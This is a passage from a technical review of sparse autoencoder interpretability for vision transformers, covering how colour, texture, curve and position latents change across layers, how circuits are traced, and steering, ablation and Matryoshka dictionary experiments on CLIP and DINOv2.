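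Colour words were the largest category in the first layer of all four encoders and had almost disappeared by the last. Texture and material words were most common in the early and middle layers and then declined. The encoders differed more in the later layers. CLIP had the highest share of objects and machines in most layers, and about a quarter of its labelled neurons in late layers were named after activities, which captions often mention. DINOv2 and the supervised ViT had more neurons for plants, animals and other natural things. In MAE's middle layers, almost half the labelled neurons had texture or material labels.

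The agreement supports the order from colour to texture to object, but Dorszewski and colleagues have no category for lines or shapes, so their results can't confirm where contours fall in that order. Their labels also don't distinguish shades of a colour. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons are labelled "green", but they might all respond to the same green or each to its own range between lime and olive.

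*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a supervised ViT-B/16 to detect which patches contained a boundary. They performed best at layers 5 and 6, with an average precision of 0.833. The line and curve latents appear earlier, at layers 1 to 3. The two results are compatible because the boundaries in the test images are lines that people drew around things, and distinguishing these boundaries from, say, a pattern on a shirt takes information from other patches. The boundary signal collapsed at the last layer, where the network needs only the class.

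The share of colour latents can fall without any loss of colour information. Each latent counts equally, whether it is a colour latent active on a third of all patches or one for a rare breed's ears. If the dictionary gains hundreds of object latents while the number of colour latents stays the same, the colour share falls. PatchSAE still found yellow and blue at layer 11.

### Corners, foreheads and places in the frame

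The most instructive latent in the study may be L0#5 in the supervised ViT, which responds to L-shaped corners. It activates only when the corner fits inside one patch, presumably because no single token contains more than a piece of edge when the corner is split across several. Shifting the photograph by eight pixels could therefore switch the latent off without changing the shape. Detectors in a convolutional network are less sensitive to such shifts because the network slides the same small filter across the whole image.

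The latent's strongest examples all contain corners that fall within a patch, so "corner" describes them fairly and they don't reveal that the label is too broad. Finding the right label, "corner within a patch", requires looking at corners that don't activate the latent.

By layer 5, the latents depend much less on how a patch looks. L5#156, for example, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. A horse's forehead and an owl's share no colour or texture, and neither has a distinctive outline. Both are in the same place relative to the eyes, but that information has to come from other patches.

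Other latents respond to a place in the frame whatever the picture shows. Kim and colleagues found them automatically with a measure of how much a latent's activity depends on the patch position. Write $r_p$ for the share of images in which the latent is active at position $p$, $r$ for its average over all positions and $T$ for the number of positions:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[\, r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r} \,\right]$$

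A latent that is equally active everywhere scores 0, and the study counts anything above 0.05 as a position detector. In a grid of $14 \times 14$ patches, a latent that is always active along the top row and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. A latent for sky that is active on 10% of patches in the upper half and 1% in the lower half scores only 0.02, so a moderate tendency towards the top isn't enough. The measure can also miss a latent that depends entirely on position. A latent active on the same single patch in every image would score only 0.03, because it is inactive almost everywhere.

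Kim and colleagues report that position detectors were clearly separated from other latents, so moderate changes to the threshold made little difference. In early layers, the detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they respond to less precise areas, probably because attention mixes the tokens. Together, the detectors cover the entire image. Lim and colleagues also found position latents in the early layers of the larger CLIP model.

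Position in a photograph is continuous, but it causes no difficulty here for a list of separate features, because the encoder divides the image into patches before the autoencoder runs. The directions of a curve are not divided up beforehand in any comparable way.

### Curve detectors and their tuning

While labelling latents, Kim and colleagues noticed some that respond to curves, as neurons in the older convolutional network InceptionV1 do. They tested these latents on synthetic images with a curve in every patch. The images vary in which direction the curves face and how tightly they bend. For each latent, they took the highest activation on any patch across all images with the same curve direction. Plotting that value against the direction gives a tuning curve.

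Each curve detector in what the study calls the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to one direction, and together they covered the full circle. This may be the third layer by an ordinary count, since the numbering starts from zero and one of the curve detectors is labelled L2#579.

This is better evidence than top images, because the researchers varied the attribute themselves and could see where the response fell off. But the tuning curves show only how the response changes with direction. Suppose a detector's response to an upward-facing curve is 0.4 for a shallow bend, 1.2 for a medium one and 0.9 for a tight one. The plot shows only 1.2, the highest of the three, so readers can't see that the detector prefers medium bends. How the dictionary divides curvature remains unknown.

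Taking the maximum can also give a high score to a latent that responds to a curve in one patch but not to the same curve elsewhere. *IRIS* (2026), a framework for measuring how selectively units in vision transformers respond to orientation, instead averages each unit's response over all patches. The two methods could give quite different results for latents as sensitive to the patch grid as L0#5.

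The study also traces how the curve detectors form. In the supervised ViT, latents for colour contrast at layer 0 feed a line detector, L1#299, which helps activate the curve detector L2#579. Curve and line detectors then combine in L3#801, which responds to the upper half of a round outline. Curve detectors form in a similar order in InceptionV1. Detectors for lines at different angles also combine into curve detectors at layer 3 of DINOv2 and CLIP, so curve detectors can form without training on class labels.

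### Tracing a prediction back through the features

These connections come from the method that gives the paper its title. The residual replacement model describes an encoder as a network of latents, each linked to the latents in the next layer. To keep it small, Kim and colleagues average each latent over all tokens and skip the details of attention. They estimate the importance of a link from latent $u$ to latent $d$ as

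$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the predicted class relative to the average class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. Suppose a "green" latent is 2 units above its median, each unit adds 0.5 to a "green apple" latent, and each unit of that adds 0.3 to the class score. The link then has an importance of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The method first selects the most important latents in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the strongest links to them, and so on back to layer 0. The selected latents form a circuit.

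In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, which has three latents per layer, green latents dominate from layer 0 to layer 5. Latents for round shapes appear at layer 6 and for round fruit at layer 8. At layer 9, a latent active only for Granny Smiths combines this colour and shape, and it persists to the final layer. Many of the strongest links join latents in neighbouring layers that point in nearly the same direction, so "green" in one layer is often the same feature as "green" in the next. Each layer's dictionary lists a persistent feature again, so the 6,600 annotations cover fewer than 6,600 different features.

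To measure how well circuits account for the output, Kim and colleagues compare the class score with only the circuit active, $m(C)$, with the score of the full model, $m(G)$, and the score with no latents, $m(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Latents outside the circuit stay at their median values. The table gives the results for 1,500 ImageNet images, as percentages.

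| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| randomly chosen latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| selected latents | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The latents do far better than neurons selected in the same way, especially in CLIP. Each percentage is the area under a curve as the circuit grows from no latents to all of them, so a score of 94.1% doesn't describe a circuit small enough to draw, such as the one for the apple. The scores also depend on a correction for noisy gradients, without which CLIP's circuits reach only 52.2%.

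A second test measures how much of the class score is lost when the circuit is removed. The loss is above 99% for all three encoders, but removing random latents also removes 78% to 90% of the score, so this test doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones well. A third test checks the links between a circuit's latents. Switching off the latents in one layer lowers the activation of the circuit's later latents by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

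Part of a circuit can also lie outside the dictionary. The method treats whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as an extra node, which sometimes contributes to a feature. One example is L3#509, which responds to the left side of objects and otherwise draws on position detectors from earlier layers. Averaging over tokens also loses information about location, which is especially a problem for shape because a shape depends on how its lines are arranged. A circuit can show that line detectors lead to a curve detector, but not which patches the lines were in.

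*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead replaces the small network in every layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate it. With all 12 replaced, CLIP gave the same top answer as before for 90.2% of a set of icon images, and its accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The 90.2% figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it measures agreement after a complete replacement rather than for a selected circuit, but it also suggests that sparse units can represent most of the information CLIP uses.

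Kim and colleagues used the circuits to correct the supervised ViT on seven ImageNet classes where it relies on something that often appears near the object. Graffiti, for example, raises the score for "freight car". For each class they traced one image, used the labels to find the latent responsible, and switched it off. A standard measure of how well the model tells real members of the class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. The labels of those seven latents therefore identified features that the classifier used. A method that examines the whole training set of each class reached 0.917 on the same measure.

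### What 200 latents per layer can support

There is less evidence for the labels of most of the 6,600 latents. The dictionary for layer 8 of the supervised ViT has at least 3,064 latents, since one is numbered 3,063, and the 200 that were labelled are under 7% of them. If the annotators chose those 200 at random, a category with a true share of 10% could easily come out between 6% and 14%. That is accurate enough to show the shift from colour to objects over ten layers, but not to compare neighbouring layers or find small differences between CLIP and DINOv2. The dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity from layer to layer, and feature splitting in the larger ones could change the shares by itself.

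The labels are based on the images and patches that activate each feature most strongly. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that these examples can mislead when the cause of the activation isn't confined to the patches where the feature activates. The curve and position detectors have their own tests, but the colour and texture features have no equivalent tests.

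The research team also assigned the categories itself, while the 16 students judged only whether latents were interpretable. Repeated cross-checks among the annotators will have caught slips, but they also push people with the same expectations towards the same interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the work is subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts. The broad order from colour to objects is the safest result, because the automatic neuron labels match it.

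### When the features appear in training

The annotations describe fully trained encoders. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed a small supervised ViT through 300 epochs (passes over ImageNet). They trained autoencoders on each of the ViT's 12 layers at many points in training, then used rank correlation to find latents that respond to the same images at different points and layers. They count a feature as migrating if the centre of the layers where it is detectable moves by more than one layer.

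Most migration happened early in training and went towards the input. No more than about 4% of the latents were moving towards deeper layers at any point. Features found after the first epoch mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to layers 1–3. The deeper layers became stable sooner and more completely than the early ones. Some early-layer features still lasted through much of the training, although the layer where they were easiest to detect kept shifting.

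The study gives only indirect evidence that low-level features such as colours and lines appear early in training. After one epoch, 70 of the 825 latents in one comparison, or 8%, responded mainly to a single ImageNet class. By the end of training, 461 of 1,406 did, or 33%. Järve and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that convolutional networks learn low-level features first. But they did not label colours, lines or textures, and many of the latents without a class have no clear meaning. They also used only the class token, which is a poor place to look for simple local patterns.

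Further training can make colour and texture neurons more common again. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP to recognise eight types of blood cell in microscope images, the share of neurons with colour and texture labels rose and the share with object, plant and animal labels fell. Fine-tuning on 200 species of birds also raised the share with colour labels but left the share with texture labels about the same.

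## Do the features do what their labels say?

A label such as "stripes" summarises the patches that activate a latent most strongly. Even if every example fits the label, the stripes may not have caused the activation, and the encoder may not use the latent to classify pictures. A latent might be active on a zebra's flank because of the head elsewhere in the picture. An encoder might also have a latent that responds to stripes but recognise zebras by their outline, so that switching the latent off doesn't change the classification.

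There are two ways to test these claims. One is to change the image, for example by repainting the zebra plain grey, and see whether the latent and the prediction change. The other is to leave the image alone and change the latent. If latent $j$ has atom $w_j$ and activation $z_j$, setting it to a new value $s$ changes the reconstructed activation by

$$\Delta\hat{x} = (s - z_j)\,w_j$$

and the remaining layers then run on the altered vector. A value of zero removes the latent, and a large value exaggerates it.

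The two tests can give different answers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied both to eight hand-picked latents in a convolutional network that recognises aircraft. Covering the image regions where the latents were active showed that those regions mattered to the prediction, especially when the cover extended to neighbouring patches. Zeroing the latents one at a time did not show that the latents themselves mattered, and the paper concluded that a single latent need not be a causal unit. Covering a region removes its colour, texture and outline together, whereas zeroing a latent removes only one direction, and other latents may carry the same evidence. PatchSAE's masking avoided this problem by removing many latents together, but it could not show which attribute mattered.

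### Turning latents up in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Sonia Joseph, Praneet Suresh and colleagues mostly turned latents up instead of off. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into only 49 patches. Because CLIP compares images with text, they could measure the effect of a latent in words. For each image $i$, they converted its similarity to 5,000 words into probabilities $P_i(v)$ that add up to 1. They then set one latent to the same strength on every patch, ran the rest of the network and obtained new probabilities $\tilde{P}_i(v)$. The latent's steerability is the squared change, summed over the words and averaged over the images:

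$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

Squaring gives higher scores to latents that concentrate the probability on few words. When the original probabilities are thinly spread, $S_f$ is close to 1 if steering moves all the probability onto one word, and about $1/n$ if steering spreads it evenly over $n$ words. Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if its $S_f$ is above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over ten words.

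Of the 12,000 latents examined at layer 11, 11% (1,322) passed this threshold. About 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word. One always led to "dragon". Another latent promoted words for trees, and a third spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words related to helicopters. Across the deeper layers, 10–15% of latents were steerable.

The steerable share was similar for the encoder's own neurons, so the dictionary's advantage is its size. At layer 11, a sample of about 12,300 latents (a quarter of the dictionary) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while 192 neurons (a quarter of the activation vector) gave access to about 50. The latents reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many units. Someone who wants to steer CLIP towards a particular concept is more likely to find a suitable latent than a suitable neuron, but the result doesn't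 show that a typical latent is easier to steer with.

A high score doesn't confirm a label either, because $S_f$ depends on how many words a latent promotes, not which ones. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would score well. A latent can also score low even if its label is right. One latent promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" with none dominant, probably because the vocabulary had no word for exactly what it represents. Latents for curves and tilted edges should score even lower, since few words describe them. The study does not sort its steerable latents into colours, textures and shapes, so it doesn't show how much of the 10–15% figure each type accounts for.

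Some of the unsteerable latents may have failed because the test was so extreme. It used a strength of 150 on every patch at once, and beyond that strength the output stopped changing. Few photographs have a dragon or sand in all 49 patches, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that such activations may be too far outside what the network normally handles. Other latents might only have an effect in combination with others.

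As in PatchSAE's dictionary, more latents are active on patch tokens than on class tokens. Patch tokens typically had 300–700 active latents, with more in the centre of the image, while tokens in the language model GPT-2 had 20–50. The class token had few active latents in the early layers and many more around layers 6 and 7. With one setting of the L1 penalty, autoencoders trained on the output of each layer's small network had 57 active latents per token at layer 0 and 368 at layer 5, while the class token's count rose from 3 to 31. Because hundreds of latents are active on a patch, seeing no change after removing one is only weak evidence that the encoder doesn't use the attribute in its label.

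### Removing hair colour and printed words

Joseph and colleagues also removed groups of latents, and one of their targets was a colour, blond. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair correlates with the label "female", so a classifier can misjudge people who break the pattern. For each layer, the researchers set to zero the latents that were more active on average for blond people than for others, then had CLIP classify gender again. They did the same for Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which a land or water background can mislead the classifier about the type of bird.

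The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group at whichever layer worked best. The strict version uses a selection threshold chosen to raise both worst-group and overall accuracy. The relaxed version allows accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%.

| What was set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
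| nothing | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| random latents | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| selected latents | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.60 |

The comparison with random latents makes this good evidence that CLIP used hair colour, or something closely tied to it, when classifying gender. The strict gain, from 77.78% to 81.11%, is small, though. The CelebA scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests a group of about 180 people, so the gain would be six more correct answers. The gain is also the best result from twelve layers and several autoencoders.

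Removing backgrounds worked best at layers 2 to 5, and removing hair colour at layers 7 to 9. Joseph and colleagues suggest that attributes spread over the whole picture are easiest to isolate in early layers, before they mix with others, and local attributes in later ones, but two attributes are too few to establish this.

Their experiment on printed words combined both kinds of test. They wrote misleading words such as "tiger" on ImageNet pictures, found the latents that became more active, and added others with similar atoms. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. Removing them raised accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading writing, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, and lowered it by 0.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The results show that writing activates these latents and that they carry much of its influence on the model's answer.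 To test texture the same way, one could print stripes on plain objects and then remove the latents that respond.

### From a blue wing to a different bird

A group at Ohio State University edited single latents and looked at which prediction replaced the original. For CLIP, they used a dictionary of 24,576 latents at layer 11 of a ViT-B/16. The linear classifier they trained on the class token recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy.

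Their main example starts with a photograph of a blue jay that the classifier identifies correctly. A user selects patches on the wing, and the software lists the latents most active there, each with the ImageNet examples that activate it most strongly. The examples for one latent all show similar blue feathers, which suggests that the classifier relies on the blue plumage to identify the bird. To test this, the user lowers that latent without changing the photograph or the other latents. The last layer and the classifier then run on the edited activations, and the prediction changes to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

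The new answer is more informative than the error itself. Arbitrary damage to the activations could have led to any of 199 other species, but the edit led to one that differs in the expected way. Three more examples follow the same pattern:

| Latent lowered | Original prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| yellow feathers | tropical kingbird | gray kingbird |
| red feathers | purple finch | field sparrow |
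| black "necklace" on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |

Three of the four cases involve colour, and the other involves a plumage marking. None isolates an outline or a curve. The group chose the examples by hand and reports no success rate, so they show that some colour latents affect classification as their labels suggest, but not how many do. They also don't show how the prediction changes along a scale. Gradually lowering "blue feathers" while raising a latent for green might reveal whether the classifier treats hue as continuous, but the published edits only reduce one colour at a time.

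The same group tested DINOv2 with a linear classifier that assigns each patch to a category such as sand, water or bed. Suppressing a "sand" latent across the whole picture changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged. Suppressing a "bed" latent changed the bedspread's label to "table" and the pillows' label to "pillow", which was correct. Suppressing a "car" latent also removed a van from the classifier's output, so the latent is broader than its name.

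The group takes the lack of side effects as evidence that its latents are functionally independent, but sparsity partly explains that lack. If a latent is already zero on a patch of sky, setting it to zero there does nothing, so the patch can change only through the attention step in the last layer. A harder test would suppress "sand" on patches that also activate latents for brown or for ripples, and check whether those attributes remain. *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for the group's code, describes a more systematic procedure that automatically finds latents for each category and records the category's scores before and after suppression.

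### Active patches and the patches that cause the activity

Choosing a latent by clicking on a wing in an image assumes that the patches where the latent is active contain what activates it. Sangyu Han, Yearim Kim and Nojun Kwak dispute this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, because attention mixes information between patches before the late layers, so a latent can be active on one patch because of what is in another.

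CaFE starts from the patch where a latent is most active and works backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer. At each step, it divides the activation among the inputs that contributed to it, until every patch of the original image has a score. The high-scoring patches make up the latent's effective receptive field. For example, a latent labelled "Despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but CaFE traces the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The latent is active only when there is also a frowning face.

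To check the scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and pasted in the original patches one by one, most important first. The latent recovered faster when they ordered the patches by CaFE's scores than when they ordered them by activation. This held across the layers they tested, with a modest gain even for latents whose active patches matched their meaning. Because the test changes the image, it is stronger evidence than the scores alone, but a few patches on a blank canvas are an unusual input for CLIP.

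Han and colleagues also reviewed the first 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 by hand. They looked for mismatches between the patches where a latent was active and the patches that caused the activation. These were rare before layer 9, where they involved only the class token, and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. With 100 latents, the true figure could easily be from 8% to 22%, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. The mismatched latents tended to represent abstract or composite ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour".

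Most colour, line and curve latents are in early layers, where the active patches are usually a good guide to what a latent depends on. They may be a less reliable guide for the colour and texture latents in late-layer dictionaries such as PatchSAE's, where a "fur" latent might depend on a dog's face several patches away.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) automatically measured how much each latent depends on context. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop diagonally by one patch. The overlapping patches contain identical pixels, so a latent that depends only on local content should be active on the same ones in both crops. The score is the average distance a latent's activity moves between crops, relative to the diagonal of the patch grid. In the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 latents scored high enough to count as context-dependent.

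These latents were mostly active on a few patches with unusually large activations. Such patches tend to lie in plain background areas and hold information about the whole image, which may be why the "Despair" latent peaks on the floor. However, the measure can't verify every label. Ro and colleagues give the example of a "dog" latent that might respond to the whole animal or just to its fur. A latent for the animal's outline could stay in place between the crops as reliably as one for fur, so telling them apart would require pictures of fur without a dog and of dogs without fur.

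### Describing the body parts of insects

A latent can help locate things even if nobody knows whether the encoder relies on it. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2 latents to find body parts in photographs of insects and other small arthropods, and a language model to describe those parts. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on the insect collection BIOSCAN-5M. Latent 4852 is active on wings, and latent 13860 on antennae.

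For each species, the method keeps latents that make up a larger share of the activity in that species than in its genus as a whole. It draws boxes around the active patches in three photographs and asks the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B which visible traits the boxed areas share. A typical answer is "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." The resulting dataset has about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

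Descriptions made with the boxes averaged 3.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.15 when the language model saw the same number of images without boxes. The paper's authors rated the descriptions themselves, and judged only 30 per method. Fine-tuning the biological image model BioCLIP on the descriptions raised its accuracy on a separate set of insect photographs from 34.8% to 39.9%, but fine-tuning on the species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the traits added little.

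The language model supplies the words for shape and colour. The latent supplies the location, and the same leg latent may be active on both thin brown legs and thick black ones. Pahuja and colleagues also caution that a latent may represent several traits that occur together, such as "elongated" and "thin". In one case the boxes enclosed mostly background, and a smaller language model described a wing that wasn't there. To work around such errors, the method requires agreement across images, and it does not assume that latents correspond to biological traits.

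### Sketches and texture images

One can test whether an encoder relies on texture without using latents, by giving it pictures with little texture and measuring how much its accuracy falls. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, a broader study of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, an older convolutional network. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either the encoder's final image vectors or the latents of an autoencoder trained on those vectors, and tested them on 50,000 pencil sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

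With the original vectors, DINOv2 fell from 83.23% on photographs to 62.18% on sketches, CLIP from 79.67% to 53.50%, and ResNet from 80.14% to 28.75%. All three do about equally well on photographs, but ResNet evidently depends much more on things that sketches lack. These include colour and shading as well as texture, so the result doesn't isolate texture. DINOv2 and CLIP also learned from far more varied images, which may have included drawings.

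Using the latents instead raised DINOv2's score on sketches slightly, to 63.38%, but lowered its score on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the classes from 75.15% to 66.31%. The dictionary therefore preserves enough information to recognise many outlines, but the classifier had access to all the latents, so the scores don't show which ones represent shape.

The study also used a set of texture photographs, but only to measure how well autoencoders reconstruct images unlike those in ImageNet. It did not look for texture latents or test whether any latent could distinguish one texture from another.

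Olson and colleagues looked for latents that match broader categories. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every class that activates it, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activate it. Across 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 latents scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. Some of the high-scoring latents in later layers were activated by all the whale, woodwind instrument or warship classes in ImageNet.

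As with label entropy, a good texture latent would score badly on this measure. If it were active on zebras, tigers and striped chairs, the smallest category containing all three would include most of ImageNet, so the latent would score about 0.003, or three classes out of nearly 1,000.

### Why a count of latents does not measure reliance

The number of texture latents depends on the autoencoder as well as the encoder, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the encoder relies on texture. If a larger autoencoder splits 40 texture latents into 400, the encoder still classifies every picture as before.

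Latents also differ in how much they affect a classifier's output. For a linear classifier that reads the activation directly, latent $j$ adds $z_j\,(c \cdot w_j)$ to the score of a class with weight vector $c$, where $z_j$ is the latent's activation and $w_j$ is its atom. If the atom is perpendicular to $c$, the latent adds nothing, however active it is. If forty texture latents add 0.02 each and four shape latents add 0.5 each, texture contributes 0.8 and shape contributes 2. Shape then contributes two and a half times as much to this score, though someone counting latents would conclude that texture matters ten times as much.

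In a real example, Ro and colleagues divided the dictionary differently, into context-dependent and local latents. They removed one group or the other from CLIP's last-layer patch activations, then trained a new linear classifier on what remained. The table shows the classifier's ImageNet accuracy.

| CLIP encoder | Context-dependent latents | Nothing removed | Context-dependent removed | Local removed |
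|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| ViT-L/14 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 10,445 of 32,768 | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

In ViT-B/16, removing 29% of the dictionary slightly improved accuracy. In the last row, removing the local latents, which are two thirds of the dictionary, improved it more. Each classifier was trained on the altered activations, so these figures show whether the remaining information is enough, not what a classifier trained on the full activations relied on. Either group of latents may be enough without the other. Testing what a classifier relies on requires keeping it fixed while changing the latents, as in the blue jay example.

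The same design could compare texture with shape. It would remove all the latents for one attribute together, so that near-duplicates couldn't compensate, and compare the loss with the loss from removing random latents of similar frequency and strength. Photographs with altered surfaces but intact outlines, and the reverse, could be used to check the results without relying on the labels. The CelebA experiment comes closest for colour, since it removed a whole group of latents and used random ones as a control. For texture and shape, the published counts show what the dictionaries contain, and the sketch scores give a rough idea of how well each encoder performs without surface detail.

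## Dictionary size and Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP

In a hypothetical case of feature splitting, a small dictionary might have one latent for all striped surfaces, while a larger one has separate latents for the stripes of zebras, shirts and awnings, and none for stripes in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two related effects. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but is inactive on inputs that a narrower latent covers. If zebra stripes had their own latent, for example, the general "striped" latent would respond to shirts and awnings but not to zebras. In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of independent attributes, such as "red triangle".

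### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Suppose an encoder represents stripes by a direction $s$, and has three more directions, one each for what is distinctive about the stripes of zebras, shirts and awnings. All four directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A patch of zebra stripes then has the activation $s + a$, where $a$ is the zebra direction. The three dictionaries in the table all reconstruct every striped patch perfectly.

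| Dictionary | Atoms | Active latents on a zebra patch | L1 penalty, zebra patch | L1 penalty, shirt patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and specific | stripes, zebra, shirt, awning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorption | stripes, zebra stripes, shirt, awning | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Splitting | zebra stripes, shirt stripes, awning stripes | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The "zebra stripes" atom is $(s + a)/\sqrt{2}$, so one latent with a strength of 1.41 replaces two latents with a strength of 1. The L1 loss is therefore lower with absorption than with the first dictionary, and lowest with splitting. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but each latent it saves on stripes can be used to reconstruct something else in the patch. Absorption is likely when the dictionary has room for narrow latents for some kinds of striped things but not all of them.

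Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that the L1 loss makes this unavoidable. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is, which rules out a "zebra" latent that always accompanies a "stripes" latent. If the zebra atom tilts slightly to supply a share $t$ of the stripe direction, the zebra latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ and the stripes latent only $1-t$. The L1 penalty is the sum of the two, and it falls steadily from 2 at $t = 0$ to 1.905 at $t = 0.1$ and 1.41 at $t = 1$, where the stripes latent is off. The tilt would fail if the zebra direction also occurred without stripes, because the stripes latent would then need a negative value to cancel the unwanted stripes.

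Colour and shape usually vary independently, since there are red squares and blue triangles. Dorrell found that independent features like these are stable in a dictionary of fixed size. A larger dictionary can still lower the penalty by adding a "red triangle" latent. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so a dictionary has more room for combined latents as it grows. PatchSAE's latents for yellow flowers and three-coloured dogs could have arisen this way. They could also reflect directions that CLIP itself uses, and the dictionary alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent, so each shade of colour would have its own.

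The proof doesn't depend on where the activations come from, so it applies to CLIP as well as to language models. However, it doesn't show how much splitting happens at a particular dictionary size, and it describes ideal solutions of the L1 loss, which trained autoencoders only approximate.

Bussmann and colleagues made their direct observations on language models. In a 300-latent dictionary for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. They also cite an earlier finding that when a language-model dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent anything new, though the proportion may differ for images.

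### Training nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has a loss that protects broad latents. The latents have a fixed order, and the researchers choose several prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the whole dictionary. The encoder computes the code once. The decoder then reconstructs the activation from the first $m_1$ latents alone, again from the first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors:

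$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{[1:m_i]}\, z_{[1:m_i]} + b\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The first latents appear in every term of the loss and the last ones in only one. If the first prefix has 60 latents, those 60 have to reconstruct every image as well as they can without the later ones, so each needs to be useful on many images. Later latents can specialise in what the earlier ones fail to reconstruct.

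In the stripes example, suppose the first prefix contains the broad latent but not the zebra one. A zebra patch has a squared length of 2, and the broad latent accounts for half of it, leaving an error of 1 in the first term. If the zebra latent absorbed these patches, the broad latent would be off and the error would be 2. With $\lambda = 1$, absorption would reduce the penalty by 0.59 but increase the error by 1, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

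Bussmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which every narrow feature occurs only together with a broader one. A standard autoencoder learned broad latents that switched off when the narrow ones were active, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features. The Matryoshka autoencoder uses two latents where a standard one uses one, so it reconstructs slightly less of the input with the same number of active latents.

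### MSAE and its 120 named concepts

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, independently developed a Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP, called MSAE. It nests something different. Instead of fixed prefixes of the dictionary, it uses the $k$ strongest latents for each image, with several values of $k$ at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2$$

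Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest latents. The values of $k$ start at 64 and double until they approach the size of the dictionary. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small $k$. After training, the limit on $k$ can be removed so that every latent with a positive value contributes.

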